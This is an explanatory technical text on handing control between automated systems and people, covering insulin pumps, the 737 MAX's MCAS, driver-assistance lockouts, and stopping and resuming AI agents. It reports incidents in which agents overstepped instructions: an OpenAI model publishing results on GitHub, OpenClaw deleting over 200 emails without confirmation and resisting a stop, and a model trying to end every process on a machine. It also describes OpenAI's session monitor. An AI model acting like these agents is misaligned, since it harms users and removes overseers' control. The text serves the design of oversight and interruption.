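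Phan and colleagues' design also retrains the network while the simple controller is in charge, to correct the behaviour that caused the switch. On a hospital ward, this would risk returning control to untested software, as learning during standby would.

### How insulin pumps re-enter automatic mode

Automatic insulin systems use several of these return conditions. The MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in 2016, could deliver insulin at a fallback rate for up to 90 minutes before it left automatic mode. The user then had to clear every item on a readiness screen before automatic mode could resume. These items could include a finger-prick blood test, a sensor calibration and a finished manual dose. If the pump had lost its record of recent insulin, it needed up to five hours to rebuild its estimate of how much was still acting.

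The estimate matters because insulin keeps working for hours. A patient might inject 4 units with a syringe at 14:00, while the pump is in manual mode. If the effect declines evenly over four hours, 2 units have yet to act at 16:00. If blood sugar is then 9 mmol/L and each unit lowers it by 2, the injection alone will bring it down to 5. Software that does not account for the injection will give another 1.5 units to reach the target of 6, and blood sugar will fall to 2, which is dangerously low. In its user guide for the 670G, Medtronic warned that automatic mode did not account for such injections and advised users to wait before re-entering it.

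Some later systems, such as Tandem's Control-IQ and Insulet's Omnipod 5, resume automatic adjustment by themselves when a lost sensor signal comes back. This is reasonable for a brief radio gap, since the pump has kept its own record of the insulin it delivered. If the Omnipod 5's software has given the maximum amount of insulin, or none, for too long, the user must switch to manual mode for at least five minutes before returning to automatic mode. This minimum dwell time also gives the user a reason to check for a blocked tube or a faulty sensor.

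Strict re-entry checks can lead people to give up on automatic mode. Berget and colleagues (2020), in *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world*, followed 92 young users of the 670G. The users spent about two-thirds of the time in automatic mode in the first month and about half in the sixth, by which point nearly a third had stopped using automatic mode. Frequent exits, alarms and calibrations probably all contributed, so the study cannot show how much of the decline was due to the re-entry checks. It still suggests that manufacturers should drop any check that rarely finds a problem.

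### The 737 MAX: automation that kept coming back

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional automation, not AI, and worked only when the pilots were flying by hand. If the angle of attack was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal tail surface that sets the aircraft's balance in pitch. One activation could move the stabiliser 2.5° in a little over nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the trim switch on the control wheel, but MCAS started again if the angle still read too high five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

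On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21° too high. MCAS, which used only that sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered these movements more than 20 times, then gave control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Small shortfalls add up quickly under such a rule. If MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5° and the pilot moves it back by only 2°, each round leaves it another half a degree out of position. After five rounds the error is 2.5°, the same as after one full activation that nobody opposed.

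MCAS had a dwell time of five seconds but almost none of the checks that should go with one. The sensor that had caused the problem was still wrong, and nothing compared its reading with that of the second sensor on the other side of the nose. The pilots had not asked for the function to resume, and no display showed that it had. Releasing the switch counted as permission, although a pilot may let go only because the present setting is satisfactory. A dwell time is useful when a condition fluctuates, but when a fault persists it only delays each new activation.

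The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced the same fault on 10 March 2019. They used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, which stopped MCAS but also disabled their own trim switches. The hand-operated wheel was very hard to turn at that speed. Shortly before the crash, the motor had power again and a pilot made two brief trim inputs. About five seconds after the second input, MCAS pushed the nose down. All 157 people on board died. On the earlier 737 model, one of the two cutout switches disconnected only the automatic commands. A human should be able to regain the use of a tool without also reactivating the automation that was operating it wrongly.

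Boeing's redesign, which the US Federal Aviation Administration cleared in November 2020, is closer to a proper set of return conditions. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by 5.5° or more with the flaps up. It acts once for each event, so the reading has to return to normal before MCAS can act again. It also can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

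Banning all automatic reactivation would have gone too far, because a protective function may need to act against a second, real danger. UN Regulation No. 171 similarly allows driver assistance to resume automatically in some cases but not others. If the driver brakes harder than the system, speed control may not resume without a separate action by the driver, but it resumes by itself after the driver presses the accelerator. Braking suggests that the driver has seen a danger the system missed, while accelerating usually means only that the driver briefly wanted to go faster.

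### Lockouts after repeated failures

If the same handover keeps happening, the return conditions are missing something. A lockout blocks further returns for a period, even if the other checks pass. For example, if a pump leaves automatic mode three times within an hour, a lockout might keep the software off until a clinician has found the reason.

In cars, lockouts mostly concern the driver's behaviour. Under Regulation No. 171, a manufacturer must prevent reactivation until the next engine start when a driver shows prolonged inattention, at least if the car has begun its response to an unavailable driver more than once. Within 5 seconds of the driver looking away, the car must issue a request to look up. It must issue a stronger request within 3 more seconds and begin its response no later than 10 seconds after that. This minimum is lenient, because a driver can look away for 18 seconds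 (540 m at 30 m/s) twice before the lockout becomes compulsory, and can then clear it by restarting the car.

Tesla adopted a longer lockout as part of a December 2023 recall of about two million cars in the United States. The country's road safety regulator, NHTSA, had found that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent warnings and extra checks, and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive. According to Tesla's release notes, five forced disengagements led to a suspension of about a week. Restarting the car does not lift the suspension.

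In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate. The agency cited crashes in updated cars and its own early tests, and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse it. Its letter to Tesla the following month mentioned 20 such crashes. These crashes do not show that the lockout failed, because a driver can crash on the first lapse, long before the fifth. The count also means little without knowing the distance driven and how many crashes would have happened with the old software.

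A lockout may also deprive a tired driver of assistance when it might help most. Regulation No. 171 blocks the next activation, which avoids the worst case of cutting off assistance in a bend. A driver who has twice failed to respond probably should not keep driving, so the car would do better to direct them to a place to rest.

The UN's rules on driver assistance are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records that a working party sent a second series of amendments to a vote in June 2026. The draft strengthens monitoring of inattentive drivers but also allows longer periods with hands off the wheel, and Norway worried that this would bring assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions. The head of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct a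 safety problem. The working party's chair invited all delegations to supply safety data. The draft would require manufacturers to report safety-critical events and submit data regularly. If those data included the number of lockouts and what drivers did afterwards, regulators could learn whether a lockout makes drivers more attentive or only annoys them.

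## Software agents stopped and resumed in the middle of a task

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions such as editing a file, clicking a button or sending an email, and other software carries them out. When someone stops such an agent, there is often no physical process to keep stable. A half-edited spreadsheet can be left for a weekend, unlike a patient on insulin. Holding is therefore usually a better transfer state than continuing or reverting, and the human rarely has to respond within ten seconds. But if an agent has converted half of a shop's database to a new format, the website may fail for every customer until someone finishes or reverses the work.

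Stopping the model also doesn't stop everything it has started. A job it has queued may run an hour later, and other agents it has launched may keep running. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a browser agent that the company has since withdrawn, describes how users could schedule a task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. They managed these schedules on a separate page, so stopping one run presumably left the schedule in place. The cookies that kept the agent logged in to websites also lasted from one session to the next until the user cleared them, so a stopped agent with working logins was in standby with its outputs connected.

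### Transactions and side effects

TS 8200 defines two terms that help identify a good moment to stop. An atomic operation is one that is guaranteed to happen either completely or not at all. A transaction is a set of related operations with the properties of atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability. In a bank transfer, atomicity means that the money leaves one account and reaches the other, or that neither happens. Consistency means that the transfer obeys the bank's rules, such as an overdraft limit. Isolation means that other operations cannot interfere with the transfer while it is half done, and durability means that a completed transfer survives a computer crash.

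The cleanest time to stop an agent is between transactions, but most tasks consist of several transactions on unconnected systems, so stopping there can still leave a task half done. If someone stops a travel-booking agent after it has booked the flight but before it books the hotel, the traveller has a flight and no hotel room.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 describes returning a system to its original state if a change of state fails. The system can then try again or stay there. This works for a file with a saved copy. TS 8200 also warns that some side effects are irreversible, and mentions material processing and manufacturing as fields where this needs careful thought. The same warning applies to an email that a software agent has sent.

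OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real example. OpenAI had instructed an internal model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model also published them on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a proposed change to a public benchmark project. OpenAI quickly closed the proposal, but this could not undo what people and other agents had already learned from reading it. Six later record-setting entries cited the proposal, including one from another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had found it and built on it.

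### Stopping after 40 of 100 payments

In this invented example, an agent is paying 100 suppliers £500 each. The user presses "stop" when 40 payments have gone through and the agent has just sent the bank its request for payment 41.

| Choice | Payments made | Money paid out | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 40 or 41 | £20,000 or £20,500 | Nobody knows whether payment 41 went through |
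| Finish the current payment | 41 | £20,500 | Payment 41 may be one that the user wanted to prevent |
| Undo the batch | None, if every refund succeeds | Nothing, apart from any fees | Some refunds fail, and correct payments become late ones |

Finishing the current payment is usually best when the user has an ordinary reason to pause, such as checking the list. It takes a few seconds and leaves a clear record of 41 payments made and 59 not started. The wait needs a time limit, perhaps 30 seconds, after which the agent reports the status of payment 41 as unknown. If the agent is paying the wrong people, it should stop at once, because an uncertain payment is easier to deal with than another wrong one. Stopping does not cancel a request that has already reached the bank.

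Undoing the batch needs the most further action, even though it looks like the most cautious choice. Each refund is a new transaction that depends on the supplier or the bank. If two of the 40 suppliers do not return the money, the company has to recover £1,000. Most of the payments may also have been correct. If the user stopped the agent because they doubted its judgement, it should not be choosing whom to ask for refunds. Cancelling is much easier if the bank queues payments until the evening, so a good stop screen would list what the user can still cancel.

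The company could avoid a partial batch by having the bank treat all 100 payments as one transaction. But a single wrong account number would then block the 99 correct payments, which may be worse than an occasional partial batch.

Helper agents make a task even harder to stop. Suppose the agent has divided the last 60 payments among three helpers. If the stop reaches only the lead agent, all 60 payments may still go out. One remedy is to give the task its own login, which all four agents share, so that revoking it cuts them all off at once. Like a switch next to the pump motor, this works even if one of the agents is not responding. Revoking the login can also interrupt a payment halfway through, so for a routine pause it should come after the current payments have finished.

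### How a resumed agent pays twice

Suppose payment 41 went through, but the agent stopped before it received the bank's confirmation, so its log ends at payment 40. When it resumes, it sends payment 41 again and the supplier receives £1,000 instead of £500. If the agent has lost its log and restarts the list, it will have paid 41 suppliers twice, an extra £20,500, by the time it reaches payment 42.

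Logging each payment before sending it replaces the risk of paying a supplier twice with the risk of not paying at all. If the agent is stopped between writing the log entry and sending the request, it skips that payment when it resumes.

Even a short gap between a payment and its record can matter. If an agent makes payments back to back, each taking three seconds, and one of those seconds passes between the bank moving the money and the agent recording it, a stop at a random moment has a one in three chance of falling in that gap.

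A unique identifier for each payment prevents duplicate payments. The agent's software creates the identifier before the first attempt, stores it, and sends it with every attempt. The bank keeps a list of the identifiers it has processed.

| Event | Without an identifier | With the identifier "June-041" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends payment 41 | The bank pays £500 | The bank pays £500 and records "June-041" |
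| The agent stops before the confirmation arrives | The log ends at 40 | The log ends at 40 |
| The agent resumes and sends payment 41 again | The bank pays another £500 | The bank finds "June-041" on its list and returns the first result |
| Total paid to the supplier | £1,000 | £500 |

Programmers call such a request idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. It protects the supplier's £500 only under certain conditions:

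- The identifier has to belong to the debt, not to the attempt. A language model that writes each request afresh may make up a new identifier, so ordinary code should create and store it.
- The bank has to record the identifier and make the payment in a single atomic operation. Otherwise, the bank has the same gap as the agent.
- The bank has to remember the identifier for longer than the longest pause. A list that the bank clears after 24 hours does not protect an agent that stops on Friday and resumes on Monday.
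- The bank should refuse a repeated identifier with different details. If the user corrects the amount during the pause, the agent needs to know that the first payment was for the old amount.

Identifiers also don't cover what the human does by other means. If the user pays invoice 57 through the bank's website during the pause, the bank has no identifier linking that payment to the agent's list. The agent should compare its list with the account's recent payments before it resumes. An insulin pump similarly needs information about doses that a nurse gave by hand.

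Consumer products partly leave this check to the user. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists a known fault that can leave the last screenshot of a task blank even when the task has succeeded, and it advises users to look at the result before they retry. ChatGPT Wallet, announced in November in OpenAI's release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), lets an agent make purchases with a saved card. The user first reviews the seller, items and total, then authorises the purchase by face or fingerprint. OpenAI says this approval does not confirm the order, so users still have to look for the seller's confirmation. A resumed agent that tried to repeat a purchase would presumably need a second authorisation, and the user might then notice the duplicate. This safeguard is reasonable for a single purchase, but few people would keep reading the requests carefully after approving many of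 them.

### What the agent sees while a human acts

OpenAI introduced its takeover mode in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that had its own remote browser. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), users could take control at any point. OpenAI also trained Operator to ask users to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated programs. During a takeover, Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what the user entered.

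ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator in July 2025, worked the same way. When the user returned control, the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped. Sometimes it had to set up the run again or ask the user to take over a second time.

These agents saw web pages through screenshots, so they had no view of the browser while the user was in control. This protects passwords, but it prevents the agent from tracking changes as a standby controller must. If a user takes over to log in to a shop and removes a duplicate item from the basket, the agent may put it back when it resumes, because the basket has one item fewer than it last saw. A better design would hide what the user types into password and card fields but give the agent a short, user-approved list of other changes.

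ChatGPT Work was at first stricter than its predecessor, ChatGPT agent. When its cloud browser launched in July 2026, it stopped a task if a website required a sign-in or payment and gave the user the page or its source to review. OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the agent pauses while the user signs in, and the password goes straight to the remote browser, bypassing the model. A second model first checks the request for signs of deception. The user takes over only for this step, so the agent misses less of the task.

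After a user signs in, the agent keeps the resulting access. According to Notebookcheck, the signed-in session stays on a computer at OpenAI. MacStories notes that the work can also continue after the user closes the app or turns off their own computer, so neither is a reliable way to stop the agent.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's open-source research prototype of the same name. The user can pause the agent and immediately take control of its browser. The screen displays a message that the user is in control and should inform the agent of any changes. The user then resumes the task by sending the agent a message.

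This makes the agent's knowledge of the takeover depend largely on the user's memory. A person who has corrected six entries in a form may mention only four. Magentic-UI has a partial safeguard. At each round, its planning component assesses whether the current step is complete and whether the plan needs to change, and the user has to approve a new plan. But a language model makes that assessment, and it could easily judge the payment incomplete if a payment page shows no confirmation.

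Magentic-UI also labels each type of action by whether it can be undone. Uploading a file is always irreversible, scrolling never is, and clicking a button may be. The agent must ask for approval before any action labeled always irreversible, while a separate language model decides whether a click needs approval. Mozannar and colleagues use the labels for approvals, but the labels would also help in choosing when to stop the agent, because a pause just before an irreversible action leaves the least to repair.

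Magentic-UI periodically saves the internal state of its agents so that users can resume later. Periodic saving would be risky in the payments example. If the state was last saved after payment 35 and the user stopped the agent after payment 40, the restored agent will treat five paid suppliers as unpaid. The agent needs to save its state after every irreversible action, or use the bank's records to determine where it stopped.

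Toolkits for building agents can create the same problem. One of them, LangGraph, has an interrupt function that saves the agent's state and waits for a human to reply. In its 2025 versions, the interrupted step restarts from its beginning after the reply, so a payment made earlier in that step goes out twice. To prevent this, the developer has to put the payment after the interrupt or give it an identifier so that the repeat can be recognized.

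### Evidence from users of Magentic-UI

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. The participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes in a file and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. They rated the system 74.58 out of 100 on average on a standard usability questionnaire. Nine found it easy to use, but only five wanted to use it often.

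Four participants found it easy to understand a task's state when they returned to it, but two found it difficult. One of those two had trouble working out what the agent had done if he did not check immediately. Two participants suggested adding a summary of where each task stood, which would serve the same purpose as the handover message on an insulin pump.

Four participants wanted to change a step the agent had already completed and rerun the task from there. This would be useful in a recipe search, but in the pizza task it could place a second order. A rerun button should therefore first list the irreversible actions it would repeat.

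*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which appears to draw on the same sessions, describes the participants as employees of a large technology firm who already knew how agents work, so they were not typical users. The published results don't include how long people took to regain control, whether they told the agent about their changes, or how often the agent continued correctly. Researchers have studied the time to regain control in thousands of drivers, and a study of agents could measure all three by having users change a form during a pause.

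In a separate test on 162 questions that required research and the use of files, Magentic-UI asked a simulated user for help on only 10% of the questions. The simulated user was a language model that had hints about each question. Magentic-UI succeeded on 30.3% of the questions alone and 51.9% with the simulated user. Part of this gain came from the simulated user doing the task, since it also supplied the final answer for 18% of the questions because the agent had not produced one.

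Running time could serve as a soft limit for such an agent. In another test, on live websites, the median successful run took 114 seconds and the median failed run took 237. Harder tasks probably take longer even when they go well, so a long run is weak evidence of failure, but it is still a good reason to tell the user that the agent may be stuck.

### The inbox that Summer Yue could not protect

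On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that OpenClaw, an agent that can act on a person's accounts by itself, had begun deleting her emails and that she could not stop it from her phone. She had to run to the Mac mini it was on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces her post, and Fortune (2026) quotes it.

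According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent had worked well for weeks on a less important test inbox, but in her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails.

Her post reports first-hand that the agent acted without confirmation and that her attempts to stop it by phone failed, but it is less clear why they failed. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the failure to the agent ignoring her commands, but an AI system wrote that summary. Her messages might instead have arrived too late to interrupt the work. In either case, the agent was in what TS 8200 calls an out-of-control state.

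Nothing outside the model seems to have enforced the written instruction to wait for confirmation. Models may also follow such instructions less reliably as a task gets longer. OpenAI found that its own models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, although nobody has shown that this happened in Yue's case. Software outside the model can enforce the same rule more reliably by blocking every deletion until the user approves it. A stop button should likewise cut off the agent's access to the mailbox and work from a phone.

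The delay before a stop matters because agents work fast. For example, an agent deleting a hypothetical five emails a second would delete 200 in the 40 seconds it might take someone to reach another room to stop it. Limiting the agent to one deletion every ten seconds would reduce that to four.

IBTimes UK reports that the agent afterwards apologised and promised that it would not happen again. The promise is not a reason to restore the agent's access to the inbox, because an apology does not change a language model's software or permissions.

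### OpenAI restores access to a paused model

Yue could decide by herself whether to use her agent again, but when many people use the same model, the organisation that runs it has to decide for all of them. OpenAI had designed the model that published its results on GitHub to work by itself for very long periods. After this and similar incidents during limited use by its own staff, OpenAI paused access to the model. It restored limited access several weeks before it described the episode on 20 July 2026.

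Before doing so, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model further, partly so that it would remember instructions throughout a long run. It also gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done. The main addition was a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions in a session, because actions that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something the user would not approve. In the payments example, each of the two £500 payments to a supplier looks correct by itself, and the duplication is visible only when they are viewed together. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if it was a false alarm.

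OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of these ratings is debatable. In that case, some of the model's processes got stuck, and it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on the machine. The command timed out and had no effect, but on a machine that was also processing someone else's payments, the same command could have stopped those payments halfway.

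The replay was a sensible check because it directly tested the cause of the pause, but OpenAI gives no figures for it, and the number of replays matters. Even if the safeguards had missed nothing serious in 30 independent replays, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The replays also could not recreate each situation exactly, and they covered only kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about.

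OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it restored access. That is encouraging, but it covers only several weeks of limited use, and OpenAI both built the model and judged whether it was ready to return. An outside assessor could have repeated the replays and rated the severity of the misses. Restoring access to a few users first was a good precaution, because a failure would affect fewer people and OpenAI could pause the model again. The company was still adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The replays need to be repeated after each adjustment, since a monitor that interrupts less often may also miss more.

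## Writing the specification and testing it

OpenAI's replays covered kinds of failure that had already happened. The maker of an insulin pump can look for other kinds before any patient is connected, by specifying what the pump does in every state and then trying to make it deviate from that specification.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 recommends that each state be meaningful for the system's purpose, last long enough to test, be visible to qualified people (through logs, for example) and be reachable through defined operations. It also warns that a deep learning system can have states its designers never identify. The handover specification can still be complete if ordinary code outside the neural network manages the handover, because a programmer can list every state of that code.

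### A specification for the insulin pump

The 15-minute limit in this table comes from the glucose example, in which blood sugar is 6.4 mmol/L and falling by 0.08 a minute. Every number marked † is illustrative, and a hospital would have to set its own.

| State | Entry condition | AI's output | Maximum duration | What the nurse sees | Permitted exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in control | All re-engagement checks succeed and the nurse confirms | Calculated rate, from 0 to 10† units an hour | 4† hours without a nurse's check | "Automatic", the rate, its maximum and the blood sugar trend | Transfer; human control if the nurse presses "manual" |
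| Transfer | Forecast of 4.0† mmol/L within 30† minutes, 30† minutes at the maximum rate, a missed check, a sensor fault or an alert from the independent monitor | Last rate, held; a preset 1† unit an hour if the sensor fails | 15 minutes | Alarm, handover message and countdown | Human control if the nurse accepts; fallback if time runs out or the software fails |
| Human control | The nurse presses "manual", or accepts by choosing to lower, keep or stop the insulin | None reaches the motor; the AI calculates in standby, or only records after a sensor fault | No limit, but the nurse has 2† minutes to answer an alarm at 5.4† mmol/L and falling, or when a blood test is overdue | "Manual", the nurse's rate, and whether the AI is in standby or recording | Re-engagement if the nurse presses "resume"; fallback if nobody answers the alarm |
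| Fallback | Nobody accepts or answers in time, or the software fails during transfer | None; a separate controller delivers 1† unit an hour | 60† minutes, then a call to the emergency team | "Nobody in control", with a louder alarm that also sounds at the ward desk | Human control |
| Re-engagement | The nurse presses "resume" and enters any insulin given by hand | None; the nurse's rate continues | 5† minutes | The six checks, the nurse's rate and the AI's rate | AI in control if all checks succeed and the nurse confirms; human control if a check fails, an alarm sounds or time runs out |

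The condition that triggers after 30 minutes at the maximum rate covers a patient who is not responding to the drug. *Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* likewise recommends that systems that give fluids call the clinician when the patient does not respond as expected.

This version adds two exits to the state machine at the start. The first gives control at once to a nurse who presses "manual", with no transfer state, because one lasting a hundredth of a second would serve no purpose and nobody could test it. The second takes the pump from human control to fallback if a nurse accepts control and then leaves.

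Fallback has only one exit, and it needs a person. Its 60-minute limit therefore can't end the state, only call more people.

### Tests from the table

Five states give 20 possible moves from one state to another. The table permits nine and forbids the other 11, and all 20 need a test.

| Test | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Each permitted move | Creates the condition for it, then a condition just short of it | The pump doesn't move in the first case, moves in the second, or displays the wrong state |
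| Each forbidden move | Sends the command directly, then again after a power cut | The state changes, even briefly |
| A silent nurse | Lets the alarm ring | The preset rate starts more than 15 minutes after the request, or blood sugar falls below 4.0 |
| A nurse who accepts and leaves | Chooses "keep" after 3 minutes and walks away | No further alarm sounds, or blood sugar falls below 4.0 |
| A sensor that fails during transfer | Unplugs it at minute 10 | The old rate continues, the countdown restarts, or the last reading stays on the screen as if it were current |
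| Two requests at once | Presses "resume" just as the monitor calls for a handover; has two nurses accept on different screens | The pump has two controllers or none, or the screens disagree about who has control |
| Re-engagement with the cause still present | Leaves a sensor cable loose, waits for the readings to return and asks to resume | The AI regains control |

Some of these need a rule that the specification doesn't yet contain. If "resume" and a handover request arrive together, the handover should win, whichever message the software reads first. The specification also needs a rule for failed moves between states. If the pump fails to enter re-engagement, it can return to the previous state, because the nurse still has control. If it fails to enter human control, it should go to fallback, because going back to the AI could restore the software that caused the alarm.

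Passing the loose cable test depends on the nurse as well as the software. If the nurse confirms, without checking the cable, that the cause is gone, the test has failed, even though the software did what its programmers intended.

Testing what happens when a nurse accepts and then leaves reveals a fault in the specification, but only if the test includes a late acceptance. If the nurse chooses "keep" at minute 3, blood sugar reaches 5.4 after 12.5 minutes and the alarm sounds. Nobody answers, so fallback begins at 14.5 minutes, just inside the limit. If the nurse chooses "keep" at minute 14, the two-minute alarm starts only then, and fallback begins at minute 16. The lower rate takes another 15 minutes to act, by which time blood sugar is 3.92.

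The silent nurse test can go wrong in a more serious way. Suppose the pump reads the patient's blood sugar as 6.4 and falling by 0.08 a minute, when it is really 5.9 and falling by 0.10. The pump follows its specification and starts the preset rate at minute 15, but the rate doesn't take effect until minute 30, when blood sugar has reached a dangerous 2.9.

Engineers therefore separate verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification meets the need. The pump passes verification but fails validation. ISO/IEC TS 8200 treats the two separately and lists both functional and non-functional testing under verification.

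With those two errors, the longest safe hold was 4 minutes. The pump should therefore start the preset rate after 4 minutes and keep calling the nurse. A short period of reduced insulin does the patient little harm, whereas early fallback would be riskier for a car on a motorway. Early fallback also removes the problem at minute 14, because "keep" would then keep the reduced rate. The alarm threshold under human control needs the same margin, which raises it from 5.4 to 6.2 mmol/L and will produce more unnecessary alarms.

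### Simulated patients and real pumps

Nobody can run the silent nurse test on a real patient. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes the usual substitute. Engineers build a mathematical model of the body, vary its parameters over a wide range to create many synthetic patients, and run the controller on each. Researchers have tested automated insulin pumps this way. The range of parameters matters more than the number of patients, because a thousand average patients would not include the one who reached 2.9. The FDA recommends basing the range on both normal and worst-case clinical conditions. It also asks manufacturers to consider how faults interact, as the test of a sensor failing during transfer does.

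A simulation made only of software misses faults in the equipment. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the real device runs against a simulated patient. *An Automated Hardware-in-Loop Testbed for Evaluating Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers* describes a testbed whose simulated patient is a fluid circuit. A pump drives fluid round the circuit in pulses, and a sensor measures the pressure for the controller. The testbed can imitate complications such as a slipping tourniquet. A test of an insulin pump could feed it simulated blood sugar readings and measure how far its motor turns.

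The connections between components need their own tests. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of systems that automatically give drugs to raise blood pressure, lists consistent units, synchronised timestamps and acknowledged messages among the things these systems depend on. A tester could send the pump a glucose reading of 115, which is 6.4 mmol/L expressed in the American unit, mg/dL, or a normal reading that is 20 minutes old. The pump fails the test if it doses on either reading.

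Testing can cover only some of the possible sequences of events, but the code that manages the five states is small enough for formal verification. This method uses software to prove mathematically that a model of the system always has some property. An engineer could prove, for example, that no sequence of commands leads directly from fallback to AI control. The proof would not cover the neural network, the patient or a motor that fails to respond to commands.

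### Testing at the edge of the design domain

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build a safety case for an autonomous system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy issued version 1.1 in July 2026, revising the part on verification. One stage of the guidance covers operation outside the operational domain model, which serves the same purpose as the operational design domain.

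SACE requires developers to show that the system recognises the boundary in at least four cases: approaching it from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. Developers have to ask three questions about each case, which makes 12 for each boundary: whether recognition could come too early or too late, whether it could be mistaken or missing, and whether the system could hold its conclusion too briefly or too long.

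One boundary for the pump might be a stopped tube feed, which the software cannot adjust for. If the pump detects this only through a nurse's update to the record, it may do so an hour late. Hawkins and colleagues allow a substitute measurement where a system cannot sense the boundary directly. In their example, a car treats the rain as too heavy once it reaches the threshold for fast windscreen wipers, which is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the car's limit. The pump could use the feeding pump's flow sensor, but that sensor would not detect a tube that has slipped out while the feed keeps flowing.

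SACE also provides a model with four states, defined by whether the system is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its domain. Hawkins and colleagues label two of the 12 moves between these states as ones that should never happen, and any list of forbidden moves should include them. In both, a system that is not operating autonomously starts to do so outside its domain.

Some of the other labels could pass unsafe transitions if used as test results. The model treats ending autonomous operation outside the domain as a move that should be safe, because it removes a high risk. But if a pump stops calculating while no nurse is present, it has ended autonomous operation and nobody is controlling it. SACE's notes describe this problem elsewhere, using the example of a ship that hands over when its crew cannot take control. A tester should therefore split "non-autonomous" into human control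 and fallback, as the pump's specification does.

### Testing the people

The University of York guidance recommends training staff through simulation outside the care environment and dry runs inside it. Both should also test whether the handover procedure works and whether the organisation can follow it in real conditions. The two methods can reveal different faults. A simulation can let a nurse practise responding to a dangerous fall in a patient's blood sugar. A dry run on the ward, with the pump delivering into a container beside an empty bed, can show that nobody hears the alarm from the medicine room or that the only nurse with the access code is on a break.

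Staff who know that a drill is coming will probably respond faster than usual, as drivers did when they could anticipate a takeover request. Some drills should therefore be unannounced. The nurse in charge must know about these and be able to cancel one immediately, so that it doesn't draw staff away from a patient who needs them.

Response time is the easiest result to record, but it can be misleading. Suppose two nurses face the simulated patient from the glucose example. One accepts after 2 minutes, searches for the cause and lowers the rate at minute 17. The other accepts after 6 minutes and lowers the rate at minute 8. The lower rate takes 15 minutes to act, so blood sugar falls to an unsafe 3.84 with the first nurse but only to a safe 4.56 with the second, who took longer to accept.

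Hawkins and colleagues report a similar difference in driving, where drivers have taken around 35 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. The average takeover time in the pooled studies was under 3 seconds. For a pump, useful measures of control after takeover include the patient's lowest blood sugar, how long it takes to stabilize, how many times the nurse reverses a change, and whether the nurse can name the cause. An observer should also record what happened to the nurse's other patients during the drill.

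### What 60 clean trials show

Suppose a hospital runs 60 independent trials and all of them succeed. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The highest rate that the trials leave open at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.049

The true failure rate could still be about 5%. In a hospital with 400 handovers a year, that would mean 20 failures.

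| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 60 trials raises the limit to nearly 8%. If the team then changes the pump, it should start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different design. If the team restarts the count without changing the pump, it will eventually get 60 clean trials in a row, even from a pump that fails 5% of the time.

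The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real handovers. If 12 nurses each do five trials, and whether a trial succeeds depends entirely on the nurse, the hospital has 12 independent results, not 60. If the team spreads 60 trials evenly over 12 kinds of test, it has only five results for each kind. Running the same software 60 times on identical inputs may provide no more evidence than running it once.

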